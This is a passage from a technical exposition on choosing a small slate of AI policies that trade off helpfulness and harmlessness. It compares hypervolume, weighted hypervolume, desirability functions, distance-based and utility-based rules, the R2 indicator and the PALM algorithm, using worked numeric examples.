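Suppose a stakeholder has a minimum for each score and accepts any policy that reaches both. For example, someone might demand a helpfulness of at least 0.4 and a harmlessness of at least 0.45. On the chart this demand is the point (0.4, 0.45), and C, with scores of (0.5, 0.5), meets it. The demands that a slate meets fill exactly the region whose area is the hypervolume. So if both scores run from 0 to 1, the reference point is (0, 0), and we draw a demand uniformly from the unit square,

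$$\Pr(\text{some policy in } S \text{ meets the demand}) = H(S).$$

This is a special case of a result in *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011). *A Portfolio Optimization Approach to Selection in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Yevseyeva, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2014) uses the same uniform draw to model a decision maker whose preferences nobody knows yet. Drawing at random is also a practical way to compute hypervolume with many scores. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots with five style scores, such as energy use and smoothness. They drew 200,000 random demands and measured the share that at least one of 50 behaviours met.

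In our example, B, C and D meet 37% of uniform demands, and A, C and E meet 33%. All five policies together meet only 41%, because none of them can meet demands such as 0.8 on both scores.

If demands are drawn uniformly, the population is rather odd. A quarter of its members demand more than 0.5 on both scores, which none of the five policies offers. Only 1% demand a harmlessness above 0.9 but would accept a helpfulness of 0.1. Demands also become harder to meet as the number of scores grows. A policy with 0.5 on every score meets 25% of demands with two scores, but only about 3% with five.

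The reference point is the lowest helpfulness and harmlessness that anyone demands. With the reference point at (−0.5, −0.5), a third of the population demands a helpfulness below zero. Every policy meets that demand, so these people care only about harmlessness. Another third makes no real demand on harmlessness. This is why moving the reference point outwards brought A and E onto the slate.

### An average over directions

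Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, found a second exact reading. Imagine a person who wants the two scores in a fixed proportion. We can describe the proportion by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so that the person wants $\cos\theta$ units of helpfulness for every $\sin\theta$ units of harmlessness. A utility function is a formula that turns a policy's two scores into one number saying how much a given person values it. This person's utility function is

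$$u_\theta(x, y) = \min\left(\frac{x}{\cos\theta},\ \frac{y}{\sin\theta}\right).$$

A policy's utility is the smaller of the two results when each score is divided by its target. For someone who wants three times as much harmlessness as helpfulness, the targets are about 0.32 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness. B has a utility of 0.74, C has 0.53 and A has 0.32. A is the most harmless of the three, but its helpfulness is so low that the extra harmlessness does not raise its utility for this person.

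The utility is also a distance on the chart. Draw a ray from the reference point at angle $\theta$. It leaves a policy's rectangle when it runs out of width or height, which happens at distance $u_\theta(x,y)$. It leaves the whole covered region when it leaves the last rectangle, at the distance

$$\rho(\theta) = \max_{i \in S} u_\theta(x_i, y_i),$$

which is the utility of the person's favourite policy on the slate. A thin wedge with angle $d\theta$ and length $\rho$ has an area of $\tfrac12 \rho^2\, d\theta$. Adding up the wedges gives

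$$H(S) = \frac12 \int_0^{\pi/2} \rho(\theta)^2\, d\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and $\pi/2$, the average of $\rho^2$ is the integral divided by $\pi/2$, so

$$H(S) = \frac{\pi}{4}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_{i \in S}\ \min\left(\frac{x_i}{\cos\theta}, \frac{y_i}{\sin\theta}\right)^2\right].$$

For C alone, the average is $1/\pi$, and multiplying by $\pi/4$ gives 0.25, as it should.

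The square comes from the same uniform population as before. A wedge gets wider farther from the reference point, so the number of demands met within a distance $\rho$ grows as $\rho^2$. The two readings therefore rest on the same assumption, and their agreement is no extra evidence for it. The square also means that raising a person's utility from 0.7 to 0.8 counts for more than twice as much as raising someone else's from 0.3 to 0.4. In our example, B, C and D still do better than A, C and E without the square, with an average utility of 0.68 compared with 0.64.

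If all five policies were available, people with random directions would choose as follows:

| Favourite policy | Harmlessness wanted per unit of helpfulness | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than 7 | 9% |
| B | 1.67 to 7 | 25% |
| C | 0.6 to 1.67 | 31% |
| D | 0.14 to 0.6 | 25% |
| E | Less than 0.14 | 9% |

So B, C or D is the favourite of about four people in five, which is why they are the best slate of three.

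The formula takes the maximum for each person before averaging, so each person uses their own favourite policy from the slate. That fits a provider who keeps the whole slate in service, or a single decision maker whose preferences are unknown, but not a committee that has to agree on one policy for everybody.

### Stakeholders who are unlike the uniform population

A slate with a large hypervolume suits stakeholders to the extent that their demands are close to uniformly distributed. Suppose instead that half of them require only a harmlessness of at least 0.85, and the other half require only a helpfulness of at least 0.85. The slate with A, C and E satisfies everyone, while the slate with B, C and D satisfies nobody because its highest score on either scale is 0.7.

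A small share of such people is enough to change the best slate. If a share $q$ of the stakeholders is split between these two extremes and the rest have uniform demands, B, C and D satisfy a share of $0.37(1-q)$, while A, C and E satisfy $0.33(1-q) + q$. A, C and E therefore satisfy more stakeholders once $q$ exceeds about 4%.

People who value policies by a weighted sum of the scores also do better with A, C and E than with B, C and D. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, A is worth $0.9 - 0.8w$ and B is worth $0.7 - 0.4w$. For any $w$ below 0.5, A is the best of the five candidates and B is the best of B, C and D, so a person limited to those three loses $0.2 - 0.4w$. The loss is 0.2 for someone who cares only about harmlessness and shrinks to zero at equal weights. The same happens with E and D when $w$ is above 0.5. With A, C and E, none of these people lose anything, and they would still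 lose nothing without C, which greedy selection picks first.

The robot experiments are a real case in which the two populations disagree. Huang and colleagues also computed the average weighted sum for random weights. In one of their two simulators, one training method had a hypervolume of 0.298, about 25% higher than another method's 0.238. Their average weighted sums were 0.776 and 0.769, a difference of less than 1%. With five scores, small differences in each score multiply, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Still, it would be wrong to tell users with weighted-sum preferences that the first method served them 25% better.

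### Floors and strict priorities

Many people would refuse to trade harmlessness for helpfulness below some level. They set a floor, reject every policy below it, and choose the most helpful of the rest. What they get depends on where the floor is:

| Harmlessness floor | Choice from B, C, D | Choice from A, C, E |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | D, helpfulness 0.7 | E, helpfulness 0.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | D, 0.7 | C, 0.5 |
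| 0.3 to 0.5 | C, 0.5 | C, 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | B, 0.3 | A, 0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | None | A, 0.1 |
| Above 0.9 | None | None |

If the floors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a person with no acceptable policy counts as getting helpfulness 0, the average helpfulness is 0.37 for the first slate and 0.33 for the second. These averages again equal the hypervolumes, because averaging over the floors adds up the same region in horizontal strips. So hypervolume does suit people with floors, provided their floors are evenly spread.

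The hypervolume gives too little weight to having no acceptable policy. Someone with a floor of 0.8 can use A from the second slate and nothing from the first, but this counts as a difference of only 0.1. A hospital that can't deploy any model below its floor is much worse off with no acceptable policy than with an unhelpful one.

If a law or company rule sets the same floor for everyone, the developer can simply use that floor as the reference point's harmlessness.

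A stricter preference puts harmlessness first, however much helpfulness is lost. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *SPA* for a "trustworthy-before-helpful" order on medical, legal and self-harm questions, where they think even a slight loss of harmlessness can be unacceptable. They define this as reaching a threshold for harmlessness before improving helpfulness. But they train on response pairs that follow a stricter rule, in which the more harmless response is always preferred and helpfulness only breaks ties.

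The two rules can lead to very different choices. A person with a threshold of 0.6 chooses B, while a person who applies strict priority chooses A, even though its helpfulness is only 0.1. Huang and colleagues warn that a generic refusal can seem dismissive to a user who has thoughts of self-harm, so the threshold is probably closer to what most people with this concern want.

Hypervolume can't represent people who look only at harmlessness. Their demands lie on the edge of the chart where helpfulness is zero, and an edge has no area. A policy with scores of (0, 0.95) therefore has a hypervolume of zero, although it is safer than A. Giving some regions of the chart more weight than others doesn't change this. Emmerich (2026), in *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement*, uses this fact to prove that another common measure, R2, can't be rewritten as a weighted hypervolume.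 R2 compares policies with an ideal point under many different weightings, and it can reflect an improvement in one score alone.

### Weighting the chart by real demands

The most direct repair is to replace the uniform population with a measured one. Weighted hypervolume gives each point on the chart a weight $\omega(u,v)$ and adds up the weights in the covered region:

$$H_\omega(S) = \iint_{\text{region covered by } S} \omega(u,v)\, du\, dv.$$

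If $\omega$ is the probability density of people's demands, Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca show that $H_\omega(S)$ is the probability that the slate meets a random person's demand. They also allow a finite list of demands in place of a density. For a list of $N$ people, the measure is simply

$$\frac{\text{number of people whose demand some policy in } S \text{ meets}}{N}.$$

A list also solves the problem with edges, because it counts people instead of measuring area.

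The selection algorithms need little change. In the exact recursion for two scores, adding policy $j$ to the right of policy $i$ now adds the share of people who demand helpfulness above $x_i$ but no more than $x_j$, and harmlessness no more than $y_j$. This share still depends only on the two neighbouring policies. The measure is also monotone and submodular, so greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee. With many scores, a developer can estimate a weighted hypervolume by random sampling, as in *Directed Multiobjective Optimization Based on the Weighted Hypervolume Indicator*.

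One disadvantage of a list is that a better policy may add nothing. If nobody's demand falls between (0.45, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), policies with these two scores get the same value, although the second dominates the first. Emmerich proves that a weighted hypervolume increases with every such improvement only if the weight is positive almost everywhere. To ensure this, the developer can mix in a small share of uniformly distributed demands, say 5%, which also allows for people the survey missed.

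Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009), in *Investigating and Exploiting the Bias of the Weighted Hypervolume*, worked out how the weight moves the chosen policies. On a smooth front with steepness $s(x)$, the density of a long slate is proportional to

$$\sqrt{s(x)\; \omega(x, f(x))}.$$

Putting four times the weight on part of the front therefore only doubles the share of policies there. Auger and colleagues also invert the formula, so that a user can draw the density of policies they want along the front and a program computes the weight that produces it. This may be easier than specifying a weight for the whole chart. But a weight computed this way no longer describes anyone's demands, so the resulting hypervolume isn't the share of people who are satisfied.

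For people who think in weighted sums, a developer may know roughly how far their weights vary. Suppose that everyone's weight on helpfulness lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A policy is then at least as good as another for everyone if its weighted sum is at least as high at both limits. We can use the two sums as new scores:

$$x' = 0.2x + 0.8y, \qquad y' = 0.4x + 0.6y.$$

A becomes (0.74, 0.58) and B becomes (0.62, 0.54). A now dominates B and the other three candidates, so these people don't need a slate. With limits of 0.3 and 0.6, no candidate dominates another, and the selection continues in the new coordinates. Emmerich calls this type of measure cone-based hypervolume and shows that it is ordinary hypervolume after a linear change of coordinates.

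### Desirability functions

Developers don't always have a survey of demands. Emmerich, Deutz and Yevseyeva (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Portfolio Selection in Multicriteria Group Decision Making*, start from desirability functions, which engineers have used since the 1960s to put different goals on a common scale. A desirability function turns a score $s$ into a number from 0, for unacceptable, to 1, for fully satisfactory. One common form is

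$$D(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & s < L \\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{s-L}{U-L}\right)^{c} & L \le s < U \\[6pt] 1 & s \ge U. \end{cases}$$

The person names the level $L$ below which they would reject a policy and the level $U$ above which they want no further improvement. The exponent $c$ sets how desirability rises between $L$ and $U$, with $c = 1$ giving a straight line.

Emmerich and colleagues read $D(s)$ as the probability that the person would accept the score $s$ if they looked only at that score. Acceptance is uncertain for scores between $L$ and $U$ because we don't know the person's exact minimum. If the minimums for the two scores are independent, the probability that a slate contains an acceptable policy is the ordinary hypervolume of the points $(D_1(x), D_2(y))$, measured from (0, 0), so the algorithms need no other change.

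Suppose a committee would reject a harmlessness below 0.4 and is fully satisfied at 0.8. For helpfulness, the two levels are 0 and 0.4. With straight-line desirability functions, the candidates become:

| Policy | Helpfulness desirability | Harmlessness desirability | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | 25% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 56% |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0% |
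| E | 1 | 0 | 0% |

For this committee, the best slate of three is now A, B and C, which has a 69% chance of containing an acceptable policy. Of the two slates we have been comparing, B, C and D has a 63% chance and A, C and E has a 44% chance.

Trautmann, Wagner and colleagues report in *Indicator-based Selection in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms Based On the Desirability Index* that transforming scores this way also focuses a hypervolume-based search on the desired part of the front. A developer could therefore use desirability functions both when producing candidates and when choosing the slate.

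The independence assumption can cause large errors when one method has to describe a varied population. The stakeholders who insist on 0.85 for one score and nothing for the other are an example. For each score taken alone, half of them demand 0.85 and half demand nothing. If the two demands were independent, a quarter of the people would demand 0.85 on both scores and a quarter would demand nothing on either. The calculation would then give B, C and D a 25% chance of acceptance and A, C and E a 75% chance, when the true figures are 0% and 100%. Recording each person's two minimums as a pair is better than fitting a separate desirability function to each score for the whole population.

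### When a group must agree on one policy

A committee often has to choose one policy that everyone will use. Emmerich and colleagues extend their method to this case by looking for the slate with the highest chance of containing a policy that all the decision makers accept. If $D_j^i$ is person $i$'s desirability function for score $j$, the probability that all $q$ people accept a score $s$ is

$$F_j(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{q} D_j^i(s),$$

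provided that they decide independently. The developer transforms the scores with $F_1$ and $F_2$ and computes the hypervolume as before. This works because a score satisfies the whole group exactly when it satisfies the group's most demanding member on that score, and $F_j$ is the distribution of that member's demand.

The chance that a single policy satisfies everyone falls quickly as the group grows. If each person's demands are uniformly distributed, B, C and D have a 37% chance of satisfying one person, an 11% chance of satisfying two people with the same policy, and a 0.2% chance of satisfying five. If one person rejects every candidate, the chance is zero for every slate, so the measure can't distinguish between the slates.

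*Maximizing Consensus in Portfolio Selection in Multicriteria Group Decision Making* (Emmerich, Deutz and colleagues, 2016) therefore looks at the expected number of people who accept the most widely accepted option on the slate. In the paper's example, five people have to book the same hotel. Hotel 1 has four stars and costs 60, Hotel 2 has three stars and costs 50, and Hotel 3 has five stars and costs 90. The fifth person wants more than four stars for less than 75, so rejects all three.

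The exact values for each pair follow from the desirability functions in the paper. The last column assumes that each person could book a different hotel:

| Pair shown | Chance that all five agree | Expected number agreeing on one hotel | Expected number satisfied separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels 1 and 2 | 0% | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| Hotels 1 and 3 | 0% | 2.75 | 3.08 |
| Hotels 2 and 3 | 0% | 2.50 | 2.83 |

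Hotels 1 and 2 are the best pair if the group must stay together, but Hotels 1 and 3 are slightly better if it can split up. Only the third person might accept Hotel 3, so adding it never increases the largest number who agree on one hotel. A very cautious policy could be like Hotel 3. If only a small minority would accept it, a slate chosen for consensus will leave it out, while a slate from which each person picks their own policy may include it. Before choosing a measure, the developer needs to know whether people will pick one policy together or pick separately.

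Emmerich and colleagues estimate the expected number by simulation and suggest a genetic algorithm for finding the slate. With a small pool, trying every slate would be simpler. Greedy selection also has its usual guarantee here, because the largest value in a set is submodular and averaging preserves submodularity.

The methods need different information from the people concerned:

| Method | What the developer must find out | What the developer must assume |
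|---|---|---|
| Weighted hypervolume | Each person's minimum for both scores, from a representative sample | People can use different policies |
| Limits on the weights | The smallest and largest weight anyone gives to helpfulness | People value policies by weighted sums |
| Desirability functions | Two levels and an exponent for each score | The minimums for the two scores are independent |
| Chance that all accept | The same, from every decision maker | People also decide independently of one another |
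| Expected number who agree | The same, from every decision maker | The same, and a larger majority is always better |

### The case for hypervolume when preferences are unknown

Defenders of plain hypervolume can reply that it is meant for use when nobody has this information. Yevseyeva and colleagues explain that covering the whole front avoids modeling people's preferences and gives the best chance that at least one option satisfies the decision maker. If we know nothing about the demands, treating all of them as equally likely seems fair.

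This is a good reason to use hypervolume as a starting point, but the uniform assumption isn't neutral, because demands that are uniform on one scale are not uniform on another. If harmlessness is the share of answers that are not harmful, then uniform demands mean that 90% of people would accept a policy that gives harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and only 1% would insist on fewer than one harmful answer in a hundred. This seems a very poor description of the public. If demands are instead uniform over three tenfold reductions in harmful answers, from 100% down to 0.1%, a third of people would insist on fewer than one in a hundred. Choosing between these scales therefore means making an assumption about people's preferences.

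Someone who accepts the uniform model doesn't have to maximize hypervolume either. Yevseyeva and colleagues, who call their own model "rather simplistic", treat options like shares in an investment portfolio and balance expected acceptance against its variance. In their tests on knapsack problems, the resulting sets covered the front less well than those from an algorithm that maximizes hypervolume, even though both methods used the same uniform demands.

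A developer also rarely knows nothing. There may be a legal minimum for harmlessness, or a child-safety group that has already said it will accept only the most cautious policy. The developer can combine such knowledge with a uniform draw for everyone else by choosing the slate with the largest

$$(1-q)\,H(S) + q \cdot (\text{share of known demands that } S \text{ meets}),$$

where $q$ is the share of stakeholders whose demands are known. The same selection algorithms still work. At $q = 0$ this is plain hypervolume, and the developer can raise $q$ as more people state what they need.

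## Other rules for choosing a representative slate

Hypervolume is one of several rules for choosing a few policies to represent all the candidates. Some other rules measure distances on the chart and are meant to represent the candidate policies. Others use utility functions and are meant to represent the people who will choose a policy. These two aims can lead to different slates even when there are very few candidates.

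### Rules that measure distance

Boehmer and Wittmann compare three rules based on the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two policies on each score:

$$d(i,j) = |x_i - x_j| + |y_i - y_j|.$$

Uniformity is the smallest distance between any two policies on the slate, and the developer looks for the slate where it is largest:

$$U(S) = \min_{i,j \in S,\ i \ne j} d(i,j).$$

A slate is representative in this sense if it contains no near-duplicates. Coverage is the distance from the worst-represented candidate to the nearest policy on the slate, so lower is better:

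$$C(S) = \max_{a}\ \min_{i \in S}\ d(a,i),$$

where $a$ runs over all the candidates. Here a slate is representative if every policy left out has a similar one on the slate.

Boehmer and Wittmann's own measure, directed coverage, counts only what the policy left out does better:

$$D(S) = \max_{a}\ \min_{i \in S}\ \big[\max(x_a - x_i, 0) + \max(y_a - y_i, 0)\big].$$

They introduced it because ordinary coverage treats two policies as equally good substitutes for each other, even if one is far better overall.

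The three responses to the hacking prompt show the difference if we again treat them as policies. The most helpful one scores (0.91, 0.18), the refusal that suggests legitimate resources scores (0.65, 0.74), and the bare refusal scores (0.30, 0.79).

| Slate of two | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful, refusal with resources | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Most helpful, bare refusal | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
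| Both refusals | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Uniformity selects the two extremes. Coverage gives a tie between leaving out one refusal and leaving out the other, because they are 0.40 apart. Directed coverage breaks the tie by leaving out the bare refusal, which loses only 0.05 of harmlessness, while leaving out the other refusal would lose 0.35 of helpfulness. Hypervolume measured from (0, 0) selects the same pair as directed coverage.

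With two scores, each of any two policies on the front is ahead on exactly one, so only one term in the brackets is positive. Directed coverage is then the same as an older measure, the additive ε-indicator. Hayes and colleagues consider that indicator more useful than hypervolume because it gives information about the utility a user will get. If people value policies by a weighted sum whose weights add up to one, nobody's utility loss can exceed the directed coverage. In the example, such a person loses at most 0.05 in utility with the pair that leaves out the bare refusal.

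All three rules add helpfulness to harmlessness, so the two scores must be on comparable scales. If we multiply every harmlessness score in the example by ten, directed coverage selects both refusals and leaves out the most helpful policy. The slate with the largest hypervolume would not change, provided we also rescale the reference point.

Boehmer and Wittmann borrow their approach from the theory of committee elections, treating the scores as voters and the policies as candidates. But they point out that the aim is to satisfy the candidates, and that the voters are used only to measure which candidates are alike. Stakeholders don't appear in the formulas. Under uniformity, a policy can get on the slate because it is unlike the others, even if nobody would want to use it.

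### Rules that measure utility

Hayes and colleagues recommend two measures that start from people's utility functions. Expected utility is the average utility that people get from their favourite policy on the slate:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{i \in S} u(x_i, y_i)\Big].$$

The average covers a population of utility functions, so the developer has to know how common each kind of preference is. This measure makes sense when different users will use different policies from the slate, or when one user's needs change over time. Hypervolume is also an average of this kind, over one particular population of utility functions.

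The largest utility loss looks at the worst-served person instead:

$$L(S) = \max_{u}\Big[\max_{\text{all } a} u(x_a, y_a) - \max_{i \in S} u(x_i, y_i)\Big].$$

With this rule, the developer needs to know only which utility functions are plausible, not how common they are. But a single far-fetched utility function can determine the whole slate.

Greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee for expected utility, as long as no utility is negative, but not for the largest loss. Suppose people value the five policies from the earlier example by weighted sums. If the slate holds only C, the largest loss is 0.4, because someone who cares about a single score gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. Adding A helps the people who care about harmlessness, but those who care only about helpfulness still lose 0.4. Adding E as well reduces the largest loss to zero. So A does not reduce the largest loss when added to C alone,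 but eliminates it when added to C and E. This is the opposite of submodular, and a greedy algorithm that started with C would have no basis for choosing the second policy, because every option leaves the largest loss at 0.4.

### The R2 indicator

R2 measures how far policies fall short of an ideal point, such as a perfect score of (1, 1), where hypervolume measures how far they rise above a poor one. Write $p_i = 1 - x_i$ and $q_i = 1 - y_i$ for policy $i$'s shortfalls. A person with weight $\lambda$ on helpfulness judges a policy by the larger of its two weighted shortfalls and picks the policy where this is smallest. R2 is the average result over all weights, so lower is better:

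$$R_2(S) = \int_0^1 \min_{i \in S}\ \max\{\lambda\, p_i,\ (1-\lambda)\, q_i\}\, d\lambda.$$

A slate is representative in this sense if people with many different weights can each find a policy with no weakness that is serious to them.

Researchers have usually replaced the integral with an average over a finite list of weights. The selected slate can then depend on the list, and the measure may not change when a policy improves. The integral avoids both problems. *Exact and Fast Subset Selection Algorithms for the Bi-objective Integral R2 Indicator* (Emmerich, 2026) shows that a policy's contribution depends only on its neighbours on the slate, as it does with hypervolume. A similar recursion therefore finds the best $k$ of $n$ sorted policies in time proportional to $kn$.

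Emmerich (2026) proves in *Three-Objective Integral R2 Subset Selection* that exact selection is NP-hard with three scores. Greedy selection closes at least 63% of the gap between a fixed poor starting value and the best possible R2, but this guarantee doesn't bound the ratio of the greedy slate's R2 to the best value.

Wagner, Trautmann and Brockhoff (2013) report in *Preference Articulation by Means of the R2 Indicator* that R2 places points closer to the centre of the front than hypervolume does. Whether this holds depends on the hypervolume's reference point. On the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the slate of three policies with the best R2 has helpfulness values of about 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. Hypervolume gives more central values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 when the reference point is (0, 0), but less central values of 0, 0.5 and 1 when the reference point is distant.

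Wagner and colleagues also show how to focus R2 on part of the front. If the developer restricts the weights to a range, say 0.2 to 0.5, the best slate lies entirely within the matching part of a two-score front, as long as enough of the listed weights point to policies there. This helps when the developer knows roughly what people care about, but the weights apply to shortfalls, so they don't mean the same as weights in a weighted sum.

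Both utility rules assume that utility is a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, and expected utility also assumes that every weight is equally common. For the five policies in the earlier example, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | B, C, D | A, C, E | Best slate of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity (higher is better) | 0.4 | 0.8 | A, C, E |
| Coverage (lower) | 0.4 | 0.4 | Eight of the ten slates tie |
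| Directed coverage (lower) | 0.2 | 0.2 | The same eight tie |
| Expected utility (higher) | 0.60 | 0.70 | Any with A and E |
| Largest utility loss (lower) | 0.2 | 0 | Any with A and E |
| R2 from (1, 1) (lower) | 0.257 | 0.206 | A, C, E |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) (higher) | 0.37 | 0.33 | B, C, D |

Hypervolume is the only rule here that ranks B, C and D above A, C and E. This is mostly because of the reference point, since hypervolume measured from (−0.5, −0.5) also selects A, C and E.

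### Testing the rules against five axioms

Examples can favour one rule or another, so Boehmer and Wittmann also stated five general requirements, or axioms, and proved which of their three rules satisfy them. They used hypervolume only to grade slates, so we checked it against the axioms ourselves and give the results in the last column below. One policy's lead over another is the sum of its margins on the scores where it is ahead.

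| Axiom | What it requires | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A chosen policy keeps its place if it improves | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ε-split-proofness | Splitting a policy into two near-copies never puts both on the slate or otherwise changes the choice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Extremism monotonicity | A chosen policy with the highest or lowest value on a score keeps its place if that value becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No | No |
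| Standout consistency | The slate includes any policy whose smallest lead over another is larger than any other policy's lead over it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outlier consistency | A slate of two or more includes any policy that is further from all the others than they are from one another | No | Yes | No | No |

Under uniformity, a policy can lose its place on the slate by getting better. Suppose the candidates are (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and we want a slate of three. Uniformity selects the two ends and (0.5, 0.5), which are all at least 1 apart. Suppose the developer then makes the (0.5, 0.5) policy more helpful, so that it scores (0.75, 0.5). It is now only 0.75 from (1, 0), while (0.4, 0.6) is at least 0.8 from both ends. Uniformity therefore drops the improved policy and selects (0.4, 0.6) instead.

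This can't happen with hypervolume if the reference point is fixed rather than recomputed from the worst scores in the pool. When a policy on the best slate improves, that slate's hypervolume can't fall. Slates without the policy keep the same hypervolume, so none of them can overtake the best slate.

Hypervolume is also ε-split-proof, provided every candidate exceeds the reference point on both scores. As with the near-copy of C, a second copy adds almost no hypervolume, so if the copies are close enough, some other policy on the front always adds more. Coverage and directed coverage can select both copies, because each may be slightly closer to the candidates on its own side.

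Boehmer and Wittmann consider monotonicity and ε-split-proofness broadly desirable, while they think whether the other three axioms are desirable depends more on what the slate is for. None of their three rules satisfies both monotonicity and ε-split-proofness, but hypervolume does. This seems a better reason to use hypervolume than its popularity.

Hypervolume fails the other three axioms, but two of these failures are defensible when the scores are helpfulness and harmlessness:

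- **Extremism monotonicity.** With candidates (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) and room for one, hypervolume from (0, 0) selects the first, by 0.40 to 0.30. If its harmlessness falls to 0.3, its area falls to 0.24 and it loses its place. This seems right, since the policy has become more harmful and no more helpful. Uniformity would guarantee it a place.
- **Standout consistency.** Compare (0.5, 0.5) with (1, 0.05). The second leads by 0.5 on helpfulness and trails by 0.45 on harmlessness, so it is the standout policy. Hypervolume from (0, 0) prefers the first, by 0.25 to 0.05. Many people would agree, because the second policy is nearly as harmful as the scale allows. The preference does depend on the reference point, and it reverses if both coordinates are below −4.
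- **Outlier consistency.** From (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5) and (1, 0.01), the pair with the largest hypervolume is the first two, although they are nearly alike. People who would like to see what a very different policy looks like don't get the chance.

### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

Boehmer and Wittmann also compared the slates that their three rules produce. They used two standard collections of artificial test problems, ZDT with two scores and DTLZ with three, and six sets of simulated robots with two scores each. Where a front had more than 200 candidates, they kept a random 200. They computed the exact best slate under each rule for slates containing 5%, 10% or 25% of the candidates.

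The results below are for the robots, with slates of 5%. Each figure is a percentage of the best value any of the three rules achieved, averaged over the six sets. Higher percentages are worse for coverage and directed coverage.

| Rule used to select | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 100% | 123.0% | 187.5% | 94.8% |
| Coverage | 79.9% | 100% | 169.7% | 98.3% |
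| Directed coverage | 51.1% | 280.4% | 100% | 100% |

The slates differ in coverage by up to a factor of 2.8, but their hypervolumes are all between 94.8% and 100% of the best. With slates of 25%, coverage differs by up to a factor of 4.8, and the hypervolumes are within 0.6% of one another. So we can infer little about a slate from its high hypervolume. A slate with 98% of the best hypervolume may not resemble other slates with 98%, and may not include a policy close to each candidate.

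We shouldn't read too much into the narrow range, because hypervolume percentages bunch together when the reference point is far away, as we saw earlier. Also, 5% of 200 candidates is ten policies, more than most committees would want to compare, and shorter slates can differ more. In our example, A, C and E have 89% of the hypervolume of B, C and D.

Directed coverage gave the highest hypervolume of the three rules on the robots and on ZDT at every slate length, but not consistently on DTLZ. In the extended version of their paper, Boehmer and Wittmann also looked at the average sum of the selected policies' scores. On the robots, this was again highest for directed coverage, with the other two rules at 96% to 99% of its value. This fits how the rule works, since it gives little advantage to a policy that is slightly better on one score and much worse on the other.

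They also found that a slate's value on measures other than the one used to select it can change a lot when the slate gets slightly longer or shorter. A developer should therefore compute slightly longer and shorter slates before choosing one.

Computation is rarely a reason to prefer one rule over another. With two scores, fast exact algorithms exist for all three distance rules. Boehmer and Wittmann prove that these rules are NP-hard with three scores, as hypervolume selection is, but trying every combination is still easy when choosing a short slate from a modest pool.

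### PALM: limiting the loss for every weighting

Kim and colleagues build their portfolios with an algorithm called PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs). They assume that each user values policies by a weighted sum, and they aim to keep the largest utility loss small. PALM first trains policies for a grid of weights, then removes the ones that aren't needed.

To build the grid for two scores, PALM sets one weight to 1 and takes the other from the list

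$$0,\ \alpha,\ \alpha(1+\mu),\ \alpha(1+\mu)^2,\ \dots,\ 1.$$

It does this in both orders, then divides each pair by its sum. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\mu = 1$, the list is 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which gives weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 1.

The values in the list grow by a constant factor because a small absolute error can be a large relative one. On an evenly spaced grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest match for someone with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 may be 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the smaller weight. A grid based only on constant factors would need infinitely many points near zero, so PALM stops at $\alpha$.

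A finite grid can be enough because a policy trained for one weight also does well at nearby weights. Suppose a person's weight on helpfulness is $v$ and the nearest grid weight is $w$. At $w$, the policy trained for $w$ is at least as good as the one trained for $v$. Moving the weight from $w$ to $v$ changes the difference between their weighted sums by at most $|v-w|$ times the distance between their scores, so

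$$\text{utility loss} \le |v-w| \cdot d(\pi_v, \pi_w),$$

where $\pi_v$ and $\pi_w$ are the two policies and $d$ is the Manhattan distance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model cancels out.

The second stage is pruning. A policy covers a grid weight if its weighted value there is at least $1 - \mu'$ times the best value, where $\mu'$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. PALM looks for the smallest set of policies that covers the whole grid. This set cover problem is NP-hard, so Kim and colleagues solve it greedily, repeatedly taking the policy that covers the most uncovered weights. Unlike hypervolume selection, which seeks the best slate of a fixed size, PALM lets the developer fix the quality and uses as many policies as that requires.

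Kim and colleagues prove that for $d$ scores the slate has at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{2}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies. For every weighting, some policy on it achieves at least $1 - 4\mu$ times the best value, minus a fixed amount of at most $2(d\,\alpha R_{\max} + \mu f_{\max})$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest total of the scores, ignoring signs, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest drift penalty. The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight and that the best values are not negative.

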